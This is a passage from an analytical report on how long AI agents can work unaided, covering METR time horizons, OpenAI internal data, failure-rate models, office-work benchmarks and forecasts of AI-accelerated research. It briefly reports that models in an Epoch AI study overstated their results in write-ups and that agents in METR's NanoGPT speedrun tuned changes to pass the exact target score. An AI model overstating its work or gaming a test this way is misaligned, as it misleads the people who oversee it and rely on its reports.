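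The kind of task matters more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building the environments in which models train and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring a training run could take a person many hours, but they would spend most of that time repeating the same check. Writing code that has to fit into a large existing system is closer to what people mean by a day's work.

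TechRadar also reports that agents have cut the time to test experimental tools from several days to one. But work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so researchers have to supervise agents closely. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs careful review before anyone runs it at scale.

People also still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who handled the first and largest stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what agents wrote in August. Anthropic seems to work similarly, but METR's *Independent Assessment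 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR as finding that AI helps mainly as a research assistant, with people in control.

### How a week and 16 minutes can both be right

Naam used OpenAI's data to calculate an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for real research tasks. For Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, the figure was nine minutes. The benchmark trend implies horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts that rely on it are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now.

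OpenAI's headline figures support Naam's estimate of 16 minutes. METR's formula needs only two success rates to produce a curve. If we use the October rates of 46% and 35%, and take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges of task lengths, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, since Naam used more detailed data and raised the result to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. But it shows that the low figure doesn't depend on an unusual choice in Naam's method.

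The estimate is a week on one set of tasks and 16 minutes on another. Most of the difference comes from which success rate and whose working time each estimate uses, as the table shows.

| Measure | Task length |
|---|---|
| Reported horizon on METR's tasks, taken as 50% success | about 40 hours |
| The same at 80% success, if that is 4 to 6 times shorter | 7 to 10 hours |
| The same in an insider's working time, if an insider is 10 times as fast as a newcomer | 40 to 60 minutes |
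| Naam's 80% horizon for real tasks at OpenAI | 16 minutes |

Naam's comparison starts from the second row, since 33 times 16 minutes is just under nine hours. The step from the second row to the third is the least certain. A tenfold gap between insiders and newcomers is the top of the range Naam cites, and the gap is probably smaller on jobs that take several hours, because a newcomer has time to learn the code. OpenAI's estimates of human time also may not always describe an insider. With a threefold gap, the third row would be two to three hours, and real tasks would still look 8 to 12 times harder than METR's.

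The rest of the difference presumably comes from messiness. METR tries to remove faulty tasks and gives the agent complete instructions, whereas an OpenAI researcher may type one line, leave out something important and point the agent at a tool that is broken that day. Failures caused by these problems have little to do with task length, which is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Doubling the length of a task from about three hours to about six cut the success rate only from 46% to 35%.

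This makes the 80% horizon of 16 minutes a poor guide to the longest job worth delegating. Someone who never gave an agent more than 16 minutes of work would miss the 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finish alone. The 80% horizon is much more relevant to someone who plans to delegate many ordinary requests without checking the results.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast agents seem to be improving. Applying the same formula to OpenAI's rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown by a factor of about 2.6, while the 80% horizon had grown by less than a third. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Neither growth rate is precise, because there are only two success rates for each month and the mix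 of tasks changed. Still, agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

If success kept falling with task length at the rate in the October figures, agents working alone would complete about one in six tasks that take an insider three days and one in eight that take a week. This extrapolates well beyond OpenAI's headline figures, but it is consistent with the company's September claim about the "research intern", because a system can do some tasks of a few days under direction and still fail at most of them when left alone.

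### Research with no known answer

Most of the tasks so far had a clear goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested models on a more open-ended task. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

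Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A manager who read only the write-up would have thought the project had gone much better than it did, and would have had to redo some of the analysis to find out otherwise. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results may reflect recall as much as invention.

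In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The two studies cover only one training method and two research questions, and their models are no longer the newest. But the failures resemble those in METR's judgment tasks and OpenAI's surveys. Agents could write the code and run the experiments, work that might take a person days. They had more trouble deciding which experiments were worth running and whether the results supported the conclusion.

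### Office work outside software

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from software, and it may not hold for other kinds of work. When METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours, Marcus pointed out that this did not mean the model could do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. His example was watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly. Three benchmarks test other professional work more directly.

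OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, consists of tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and property managers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, though some take weeks. The model gets the instructions and any files it needs and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

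This appears to put office work at the edge of the weak-agent stage, with higher success rates than in software, but matching a professional's document is only part of doing the job. Finding the relevant files and deciding what the client needs can take most of the time, and in GDPval's tasks this had already been done. A model also wins a comparison if the human's work was poor, and one that matches the expert 83% of the time might still make a disastrous mistake on some of the remaining tasks.

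The Remote Labor Index uses longer jobs and a stricter standard. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29 hours, so more than half fall within the weak-agent stage. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Rejected submissions included corrupt files, incomplete work and work that looked amateurish.

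That result shows how misleading a software horizon can be for other fields, though it predates even Claude Opus 4.5 and so can't show how current agents would do. The best agents of the time could do software tasks of several hours about half the time, yet they failed nearly all of these projects. Many of the projects depend on seeing whether a drawing or an animation looks right, and Kwa estimates that horizons for work done by looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Agents also have no quick way to test whether a client will like a floor plan.

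APEX-Agents, a benchmark the data company Mercor released in January 2026, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In each of its 480 tasks, the agent works in a simulated project with emails, spreadsheets and other files, and has to find the right information before using it. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt. GPT-5.2, which had beaten or matched professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons a month earlier, did no better. The two benchmarks score work differently, but having to find the material, which is a large part of most office jobs, probably accounts for some of the gap.

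### Where weak AI agents have arrived

The weak-agent stage has begun for software work whose results can be verified. The billing migration described at the start of this report is an example, since anyone can compare the balances before and after. If the records are reasonably well documented, one of the best current agents would have roughly an even chance of finishing the week's work, and a better chance if somebody is available to answer questions. The company should still keep the agent away from the live records until the totals match.

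Agents cannot clearly do days of work yet in everyday programming at a large company. At OpenAI, agents working alone had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, and they succeeded at only about a third of tasks approaching a full working day. An engineer who steps in when the agent gets stuck can get considerably longer tasks done. Companies with worse documentation than OpenAI, or with staff less practiced at writing instructions, should probably expect less.

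In research, agents can do days of engineering if a person has chosen the question and will check the answer. They have not shown that they can reliably both choose the question and check the answer themselves, even on a project that would take a person only a week or two.

For law, finance, consulting and similar work, the benchmarks show only that by early 2026 models could often produce a document that would take a professional about a day, provided someone had gathered the material. It is still unclear whether agents can now do a week of such work when files are missing and they have to ask colleagues for them. The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index came from 2025 agents. Agents have improved at software work since then, which is a reason to expect a higher score today, but their ability to do a week of programming doesn't show that they can do a week of design work.

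## Why weeks of work but not months?

AI agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. Their success rate falls quickly in some kinds of work and slowly in others, but researchers have not found a task length at which agents suddenly stop working. If agents can do weeks of work but not months, the most likely reason is that mistakes accumulate over a long project and become harder to catch. Slow feedback, poor memory, changing goals and cost may add to the problem, though the evidence for each is uneven.

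### Mistakes that add up

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% time horizon, h, works like a half-life. The chance that it completes a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

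An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 87% of tasks that take a person a day, 50% of those that take a week, 6% of those that take a month and 0.02% of those that take three months. It would complete 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks. If the formula is right, an agent can be useful for a week's work and nearly useless for a month's, even though there is no special threshold between the two.

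Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing at any of them means failing at the whole task. So an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so if the agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right.

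The formula counts only mistakes that the agent never repairs. An agent migrating a billing system might mismatch two fields on Monday, notice on Wednesday that the totals are wrong, and fix the conversion program. It would have lost some time but would not have failed.

Agents must fix a lot of their own mistakes, because even the best models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

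An agent that got 97% of its steps right and never corrected a mistake would have about an even chance of failing within 23 steps. A week of programming takes far more steps than that. The steps in real work are probably easier for models than these questions, which the researchers built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters little in most programming. Even so, agents could hardly finish jobs that long without catching many of their own errors.

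### What checking can do

A person can stop mistakes from accumulating by checking the work partway through. Suppose a manager splits a month-long project into four week-long pieces, checks each one and has the agent redo any that fail. At a 50% success rate, each piece takes two attempts on average, so the project takes an average of eight week-long attempts. Without the split, it would take an average of 16 month-long attempts.

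The manager can be sure of a sound result only by catching every error. If the manager misses one faulty piece in ten, the chance that all four accepted pieces are sound falls to 68%. It falls to 48% if the manager misses one in five, and back to 6% if the manager accepts everything. For a three-month project in 12 pieces, missing one faulty piece in ten leaves a 32% chance that all of them are sound.

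Checking also takes time. If the manager needs a day to check each week of work, the eight checks take 64 hours, or 40% of the time a person would need for the project. If each check takes half a week, they take 160 hours, as long as doing the project alone. Smaller pieces help when the work is easy to divide. With 20 day-long pieces, the agent needs about 23 attempts, and if checking still takes a fifth as long as the work, it takes about 37 hours instead of 64. But someone has to define all 20 pieces, and they may not fit together even if each passes its own check.

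Whether an agent can do a month of work depends partly on how quickly and reliably someone can check a week of it. Someone can check a billing migration in minutes by comparing the totals, but if the agent is changing how the company charges customers, nobody may be able to tell after one week whether the work was good.

Eight attempts is also optimistic, because it assumes that each retry of a failed piece still has a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way. So the manager would often have to explain what went wrong, divide the piece further or do the work themselves.

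### How well the formula fits

Ord's formula fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated its 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about one eleventh.

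Gus Hamilton (2026) then reanalyzed METR's results with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's original formula when k is 1. If k is below 1, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6.

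The table applies three curves to an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's logistic curve and assumes the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's results.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a day's task | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| Success on a week's task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a month's task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
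| Success on a three-month task | 0.02% | 5% | 11% |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

With a falling failure rate, the agent finishes one month-long project in five instead of one in sixteen. Its success rate declines much more gently, but is still too low for most employers. The correction also lowers its estimated success rate on short tasks, where employers might have hoped not to check its work.

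The data are not enough to tell which of the last two columns is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted the other seven. The curves differ most at the extremes, and Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so every figure for a month or more is extrapolated well beyond the evidence.

It is also unclear why the failure rate falls. Agents may get better at a task as they work on it, perhaps because they learn how the code fits together. But the overall failure rate would also fall if each task had a constant rate and some tasks were easier than others. Agents would fail at the hard tasks early, so the tasks still going after several hours would mostly be easy. Ord raised this possibility in the original paper, and it fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks near its horizon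 and always failed at others.

Hamilton estimates k at about 0.37 for the people METR timed, so their success falls off even more slowly as tasks get longer. This may be because people are better at recovering from mistakes, but METR's figures also combine workers of different ability, which would make the decline look slower too. Larger models failed less often overall, but Hamilton found no sign that k had moved towards the human value. If that continues, agents will reach month-long tasks by making fewer mistakes throughout, and their success will still fall off faster than people's.

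Success rates on real work at OpenAI also fell more gradually with task length than Ord's first formula predicts. Under that formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 46% that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks would have fallen to 21% for tasks twice as long. The actual rate was 35%.

### Slow feedback

Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers, to this method. The method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

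Months-long projects are often hard to practice repeatedly and slow to show results. A model can practice fixing a bug thousands of times because a test shows within minutes whether each attempt worked, but it can't change a company's prices thousands of times and wait each time to see which customers leave. The skills that matter most over several months may therefore be the hardest to train.

Slow feedback also does damage during the project, since an early mistake can affect months of later work before anyone notices it. People deal with this by finding a quicker test. METR (2026) gives the example of a new method for training large AI models. A developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn how well the method really works, so researchers try it on a small model first. A company could likewise test its new prices on a few customers. An agent could run many of these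 trials, but somebody has to know whether good trial results predict good results later.

Agents can also learn to pass the quick test without achieving its purpose. METR saw this when it ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Some of the agents' changes worked only because the agents had tuned them to the exact score they needed. For example, one agent froze part of the model just before the model reached the target score. The contest's maintainer thought the underlying technique was reasonable but would have rejected this version as too brittle.

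### Memory and learning on the job

People get better at a long project while they work on it. One regular contributor told METR that their first speedrun record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the code and how to submit a result. Their most recent took about 10 minutes, though they didn't consider that typical. They had spent roughly 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and chatting about it with others.

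A language model doesn't normally change while it works, so what an agent learns on Monday is available on Thursday only if it is still in the text the model is processing or in notes the agent can look up. Notes are probably good enough for facts, such as which customers have duplicate records. They are less likely to replace the sense an employee develops over months of which requests from the sales team will still matter next week.

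A software project's files can hold much of what an agent needs to remember. The agents that did the large rewrites of 2026 could reread the old program, the new code and the test results at any time. A pricing project leaves a less complete record, because people settle some things in meetings and others without saying them aloud.

METR's tests tell us little about this problem, because METR gives its human testers much less context than professionals have in their own jobs. If forgetting were already a major cause of failure, we would expect agents to fail more often later in a task, when they have lost track of early decisions. Hamilton found that they fail less often as a task goes on. But the longest tasks in that analysis took people about 30 hours, and forgetting could still become a serious problem over several months.

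### Changing goals and other people

Agents make many mistakes on even short tasks that depend on other people's messages and plans. ShellBench, a benchmark built from records of how people use agents, tests them on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three identical tries in fewer than half of the cases. Agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of attempts at one task, and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts at another.

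These are everyday errands, so length can't be the main reason for the failures. Messiness seems to lower success on tasks of every length, including those that take a few minutes. It would affect months-long projects more because they usually contain more messy work, but that is no reason to expect a limit at one month in particular.

Over several months, though, correct work can become wrong. Suppose an agent writes software for a pricing plan in the first month and the manager correctly approves it. In the third month, the lawyers reject the plan. No check in the first month could have caught this. Dividing the project into weekly pieces doesn't help unless the agent or its supervisor notices that the lawyers' decision affects pieces that have already passed, and goes back to them.

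Speed helps less here as well. An agent may write the software in an afternoon and then wait two weeks for the lawyers.

### Cost and running out of ideas

Even an agent that could finish a months-long project might cost more than a person. METR compares the two using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below this level and less on budgets above it.

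METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun. It calculated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past records. It then let six models work on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on a five-day run. The models started from a version whose training time people had already cut from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half.

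The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, the equivalent of one or two human contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. This conversion is rough because computing for experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used that computing inefficiently.

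The results also depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

These agents kept working but ran out of good ideas, which is a different problem from accumulating mistakes. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them small changes to the same settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR suggests that an agent can find only certain types of improvement, so a second run will mostly turn up what the first one found. Retrying and checking work well against random mistakes but would do little about this. On a project that needs new ideas for months, even an agent that never broke anything could stop making progress early.

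Newer models seem to keep making progress for longer. The older models stopped improving almost immediately, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars had been spent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were already available. People and agents working together might also do better than either alone, which METR did not measure.

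The price of running agents is a weaker explanation. Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. Ord warns that costs could grow faster than horizons, which would make the best agents less competitive even as they became more capable. If the 3% figure holds for week-long tasks, the eight attempts in the earlier example would cost about 10 hours of a person's wages. Checking them at a day each would take 64 hours of the manager's time, which would still be the main expense.

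### The case against a sharp limit

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that task length matters less than METR's curve implies. The researchers took more than 3,000 tasks that involve at least some text from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and wrote realistic examples of them. More than 40 language models attempted these examples. People with experience of the work gave the results over 17,000 ratings and reported how long each task would normally take, from a few minutes to several weeks.

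Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A result counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits as at least "minimally sufficient". From the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by about 7.6 percentage points. If the same slope continued, a model that succeeded at 60% of day-long tasks would succeed at about 50% of month-long ones. Under Ord's original formula, the same model would almost never finish a month-long task.

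Even in computer and mathematical occupations, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by only about 6 points. In most groups of occupations, the study found no detectable effect of length. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope reflects how many steps depend on one another. Suppose a consultant spends two weeks describing 20 separate markets. A mistake about one market doesn't affect the other 19 descriptions, and the client may still find the report acceptable. In a two-week software project, one mistake can stop the whole program from working. If this is right, agents could do months of this kind of consulting well before they could do months of programming.

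But the study leaves out much of what makes long projects difficult. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models didn't have to open files, use other software or consult colleagues. Most of the tasks would take a person between 20 minutes and 10 hours, so the study provides little evidence about week-long work. The task lengths are also raters' estimates, and errors in them would make the curve look flatter than it is.

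The results also depend on the study's low standard for success. In spring 2024, the best models reached a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours if the work only had to be minimally sufficient, but on tasks of nine minutes if it had to be of average quality. The study is good evidence that models can write an acceptable document about a subject that would take a person days to cover, but much weaker evidence that agents can manage a project for that long.

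Teams of agents might also get past the limit. According to AI Productivity, Cotra argues that a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks, many of which agents can do at the same time. Working in parallel shortens the project but doesn't by itself reduce mistakes. With the falling failure rate in the table, one agent has a 20% chance of completing a month's work. If four new agents each did a week of it and nobody checked their work, the chance that all four would succeed would be 6%, because each would go through the early period, when failures are most common.

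A team of AI agents does better if some of them check the others' work. With no human checking, an AI checker that missed one faulty piece in five would raise the chance of a sound month's work to 48%. But copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes they tend to make. Machine-checkable proofs largely avoid this problem, though few office projects can be checked that reliably.

It is also possible that months of work require few skills beyond those needed for a week. An agent doing a week-long migration already has to make a plan, keep track of it, and notice and fix problems. Once it does these things reliably, a month of work may not be much harder. Nguyen and Fithian found a precedent at a much smaller scale in METR's data, where difficulty plateaus between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

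Cotra thinks a 100-hour task differs from a 5-hour one in more than length, because it requires more planning, error recovery and judgment. But 100 hours is already two and a half weeks of work. An agent that can do a task of that length already has many of the skills a month-long task requires, so this argument suggests a difficult step before the weak-agent stage, or early in it, more than it suggests one at the end.

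The pricing project would still require decisions that a migration doesn't. When the first customers complain, someone has to decide whether to change the plan or wait for the complaints to die down, and it may take half a year to learn which choice was right. An agent could get very good at week-long tasks without ever practicing a decision like that.

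## How long will this stage last?

If agents keep improving at the latest reported rate, they will be able to do a month of work on tasks like METR's by about mid-2027. At that rate, they would not be able to do a month of work on ordinary workplace requests until 2029, and their reliability on those requests seems to be improving much more slowly than on tests.

### From a week to a month

Reports of METR's November 2026 update put the best time horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. A working month is 160 hours, so the horizon has to double twice to reach it. That takes about 7 months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or 14 months at the older doubling time of 7 months. If "months" means at least three months, the stage ends at 480 hours, which is 3.6 doublings away. That takes about 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

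The general formula is

time = D × log₂(H / h)

where D is the doubling time, h is the current horizon and H is the horizon at which the stage ends.

The answer depends heavily on the starting horizon. An employer who needs agents to succeed four times out of five has to start from the 80% horizon, which is about 8 hours instead of 40. Naam's estimate for real requests at OpenAI is 16 minutes, one-thirtieth of those 8 hours. In the table, the lower figure in each range assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the higher figure assumes that it doubles every 7 months.

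| | Horizon in late 2026 | Time until a month of work | Time until three months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 7 to 14 months | 13 to 25 months |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | about 8 hours | 16 to 30 months | 21 to 41 months |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 16 minutes | 33 to 65 months | 39 to 76 months |

Measuring agents by a stricter standard delays the start of this stage but doesn't make it longer, because going from a day of work to a month takes 4.3 doublings of task length, or 16 to 30 months, under any standard. At 50% success on METR's tasks, the stage began around the start of 2026. At 80% success it is only beginning now, and for real tasks at OpenAI it would begin in another 18 to 34 months.

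The last row assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on tests, but Naam argues that the gap between the two is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew by less than a third from March to October, so it would take at least 17 months to double. At that pace, it would take more than 13 years to reach a month of work. The 50% horizon on the same work grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, and would reach a month in about two and a half years. Both estimates rest on too little data to be serious forecasts, but the difference between them shows how much the answer depends on whether an employer needs agents to be dependable or only to succeed fairly often.

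The stage could also end before agents can do a month of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* spells out a consequence of Cotra's argument that long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. If the argument is entirely right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. That is one doubling from 40 hours. But "consistently" sounds more like 80% success, and at that success rate agents would start from 8 hours and take about a year to reach 80, even at the faster rate of progress.

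Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take a person two months. An agent would need a 320-hour horizon just to divide the project, which is three doublings from a week.

Doublings may also get faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, mentions a common expectation that agents able to plan and correct their errors over several weeks will soon manage several months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, going from a week to a month (the first row of the table) would take 6.8 months instead of 7.2. The effect would be much larger for real work, where going from 16 minutes to a month would take 22 months instead of 33.

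### Is progress speeding up?

In early 2026 there was a good argument that progress would slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which companies had been able to expand very quickly because it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it used a large part, they would no longer be able to expand it so quickly, and the post predicted that the doubling time would return to 7 months during 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

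METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests that progress inside the company has sped up a lot. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

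The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend.

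If the growth of time horizons had sped up in the same proportion, the doubling time would have fallen from January's 4.3 months to about 2.2, and agents would go from week-long to month-long tasks in a little over four months. The reported doubling time fell only to 3.6 months. The study is therefore a reason to think the lower figures in the table could be too high, but it doesn't justify halving them.

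Outsiders can't check most of the study because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team had some disagreements.

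The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR estimates that the company's progress only doubled. Either the staff greatly overestimate the help they get, or most of their added productivity doesn't lead to faster progress on models. The second explanation would mean that something other than researchers' speed is already limiting Anthropic's progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final view.

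### Faster or just more expensive?

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. If so, companies have sped up largely by spending more. Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of AI improving itself and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

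METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it could still have come from faster growth in research budgets. Those budgets also pay for experiments, staff and running thousands of agents, and spending on these could have risen faster than spending on training. This explanation is harder to reconcile with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, unless much of the extra money was spent on using AI.

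How long this stage lasts depends partly on why AI progress has sped up. If AI is making research cheaper, progress could speed up further without anyone deciding to spend more. If the speedup comes from companies spending more, it will last only as long as investors keep funding them. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence*, thinks AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending, and that a market crash could lead to big cuts. He also lists other explanations of METR's result, including a one-time jump and companies tuning their models to the measures.

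*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) analyzes when AI's help with AI research would become self-sustaining. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and the outcome depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before. In a simplified version with one loop, suppose every 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%. That 5% then leads to 2.5%, and so on, so the gains add up to only 20%. If each 10% led to more than 10%, every round would be bigger than the last. From existing data, Wu calculated in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

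Wu also allows for AI getting better at the tests companies use in AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. There is some evidence of such uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found clear acceleration in three of four measures of progress, all three focused on programming and maths. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change. Still, the weak-agent stage could be over in programming when it is just starting in work that is harder to check.

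### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, now expects this stage to be very short. In its November 2026 update, as quoted by thezvi, the group predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", AI that can take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. Its forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such AI would end the weak-agent stage everywhere, including in kinds of work where the stage hasn't clearly begun. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

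METR's study was the biggest influence on the update. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of it arriving in 2027 is below 50%, and that people who changed their minds so much because of one report should have changed them months earlier.

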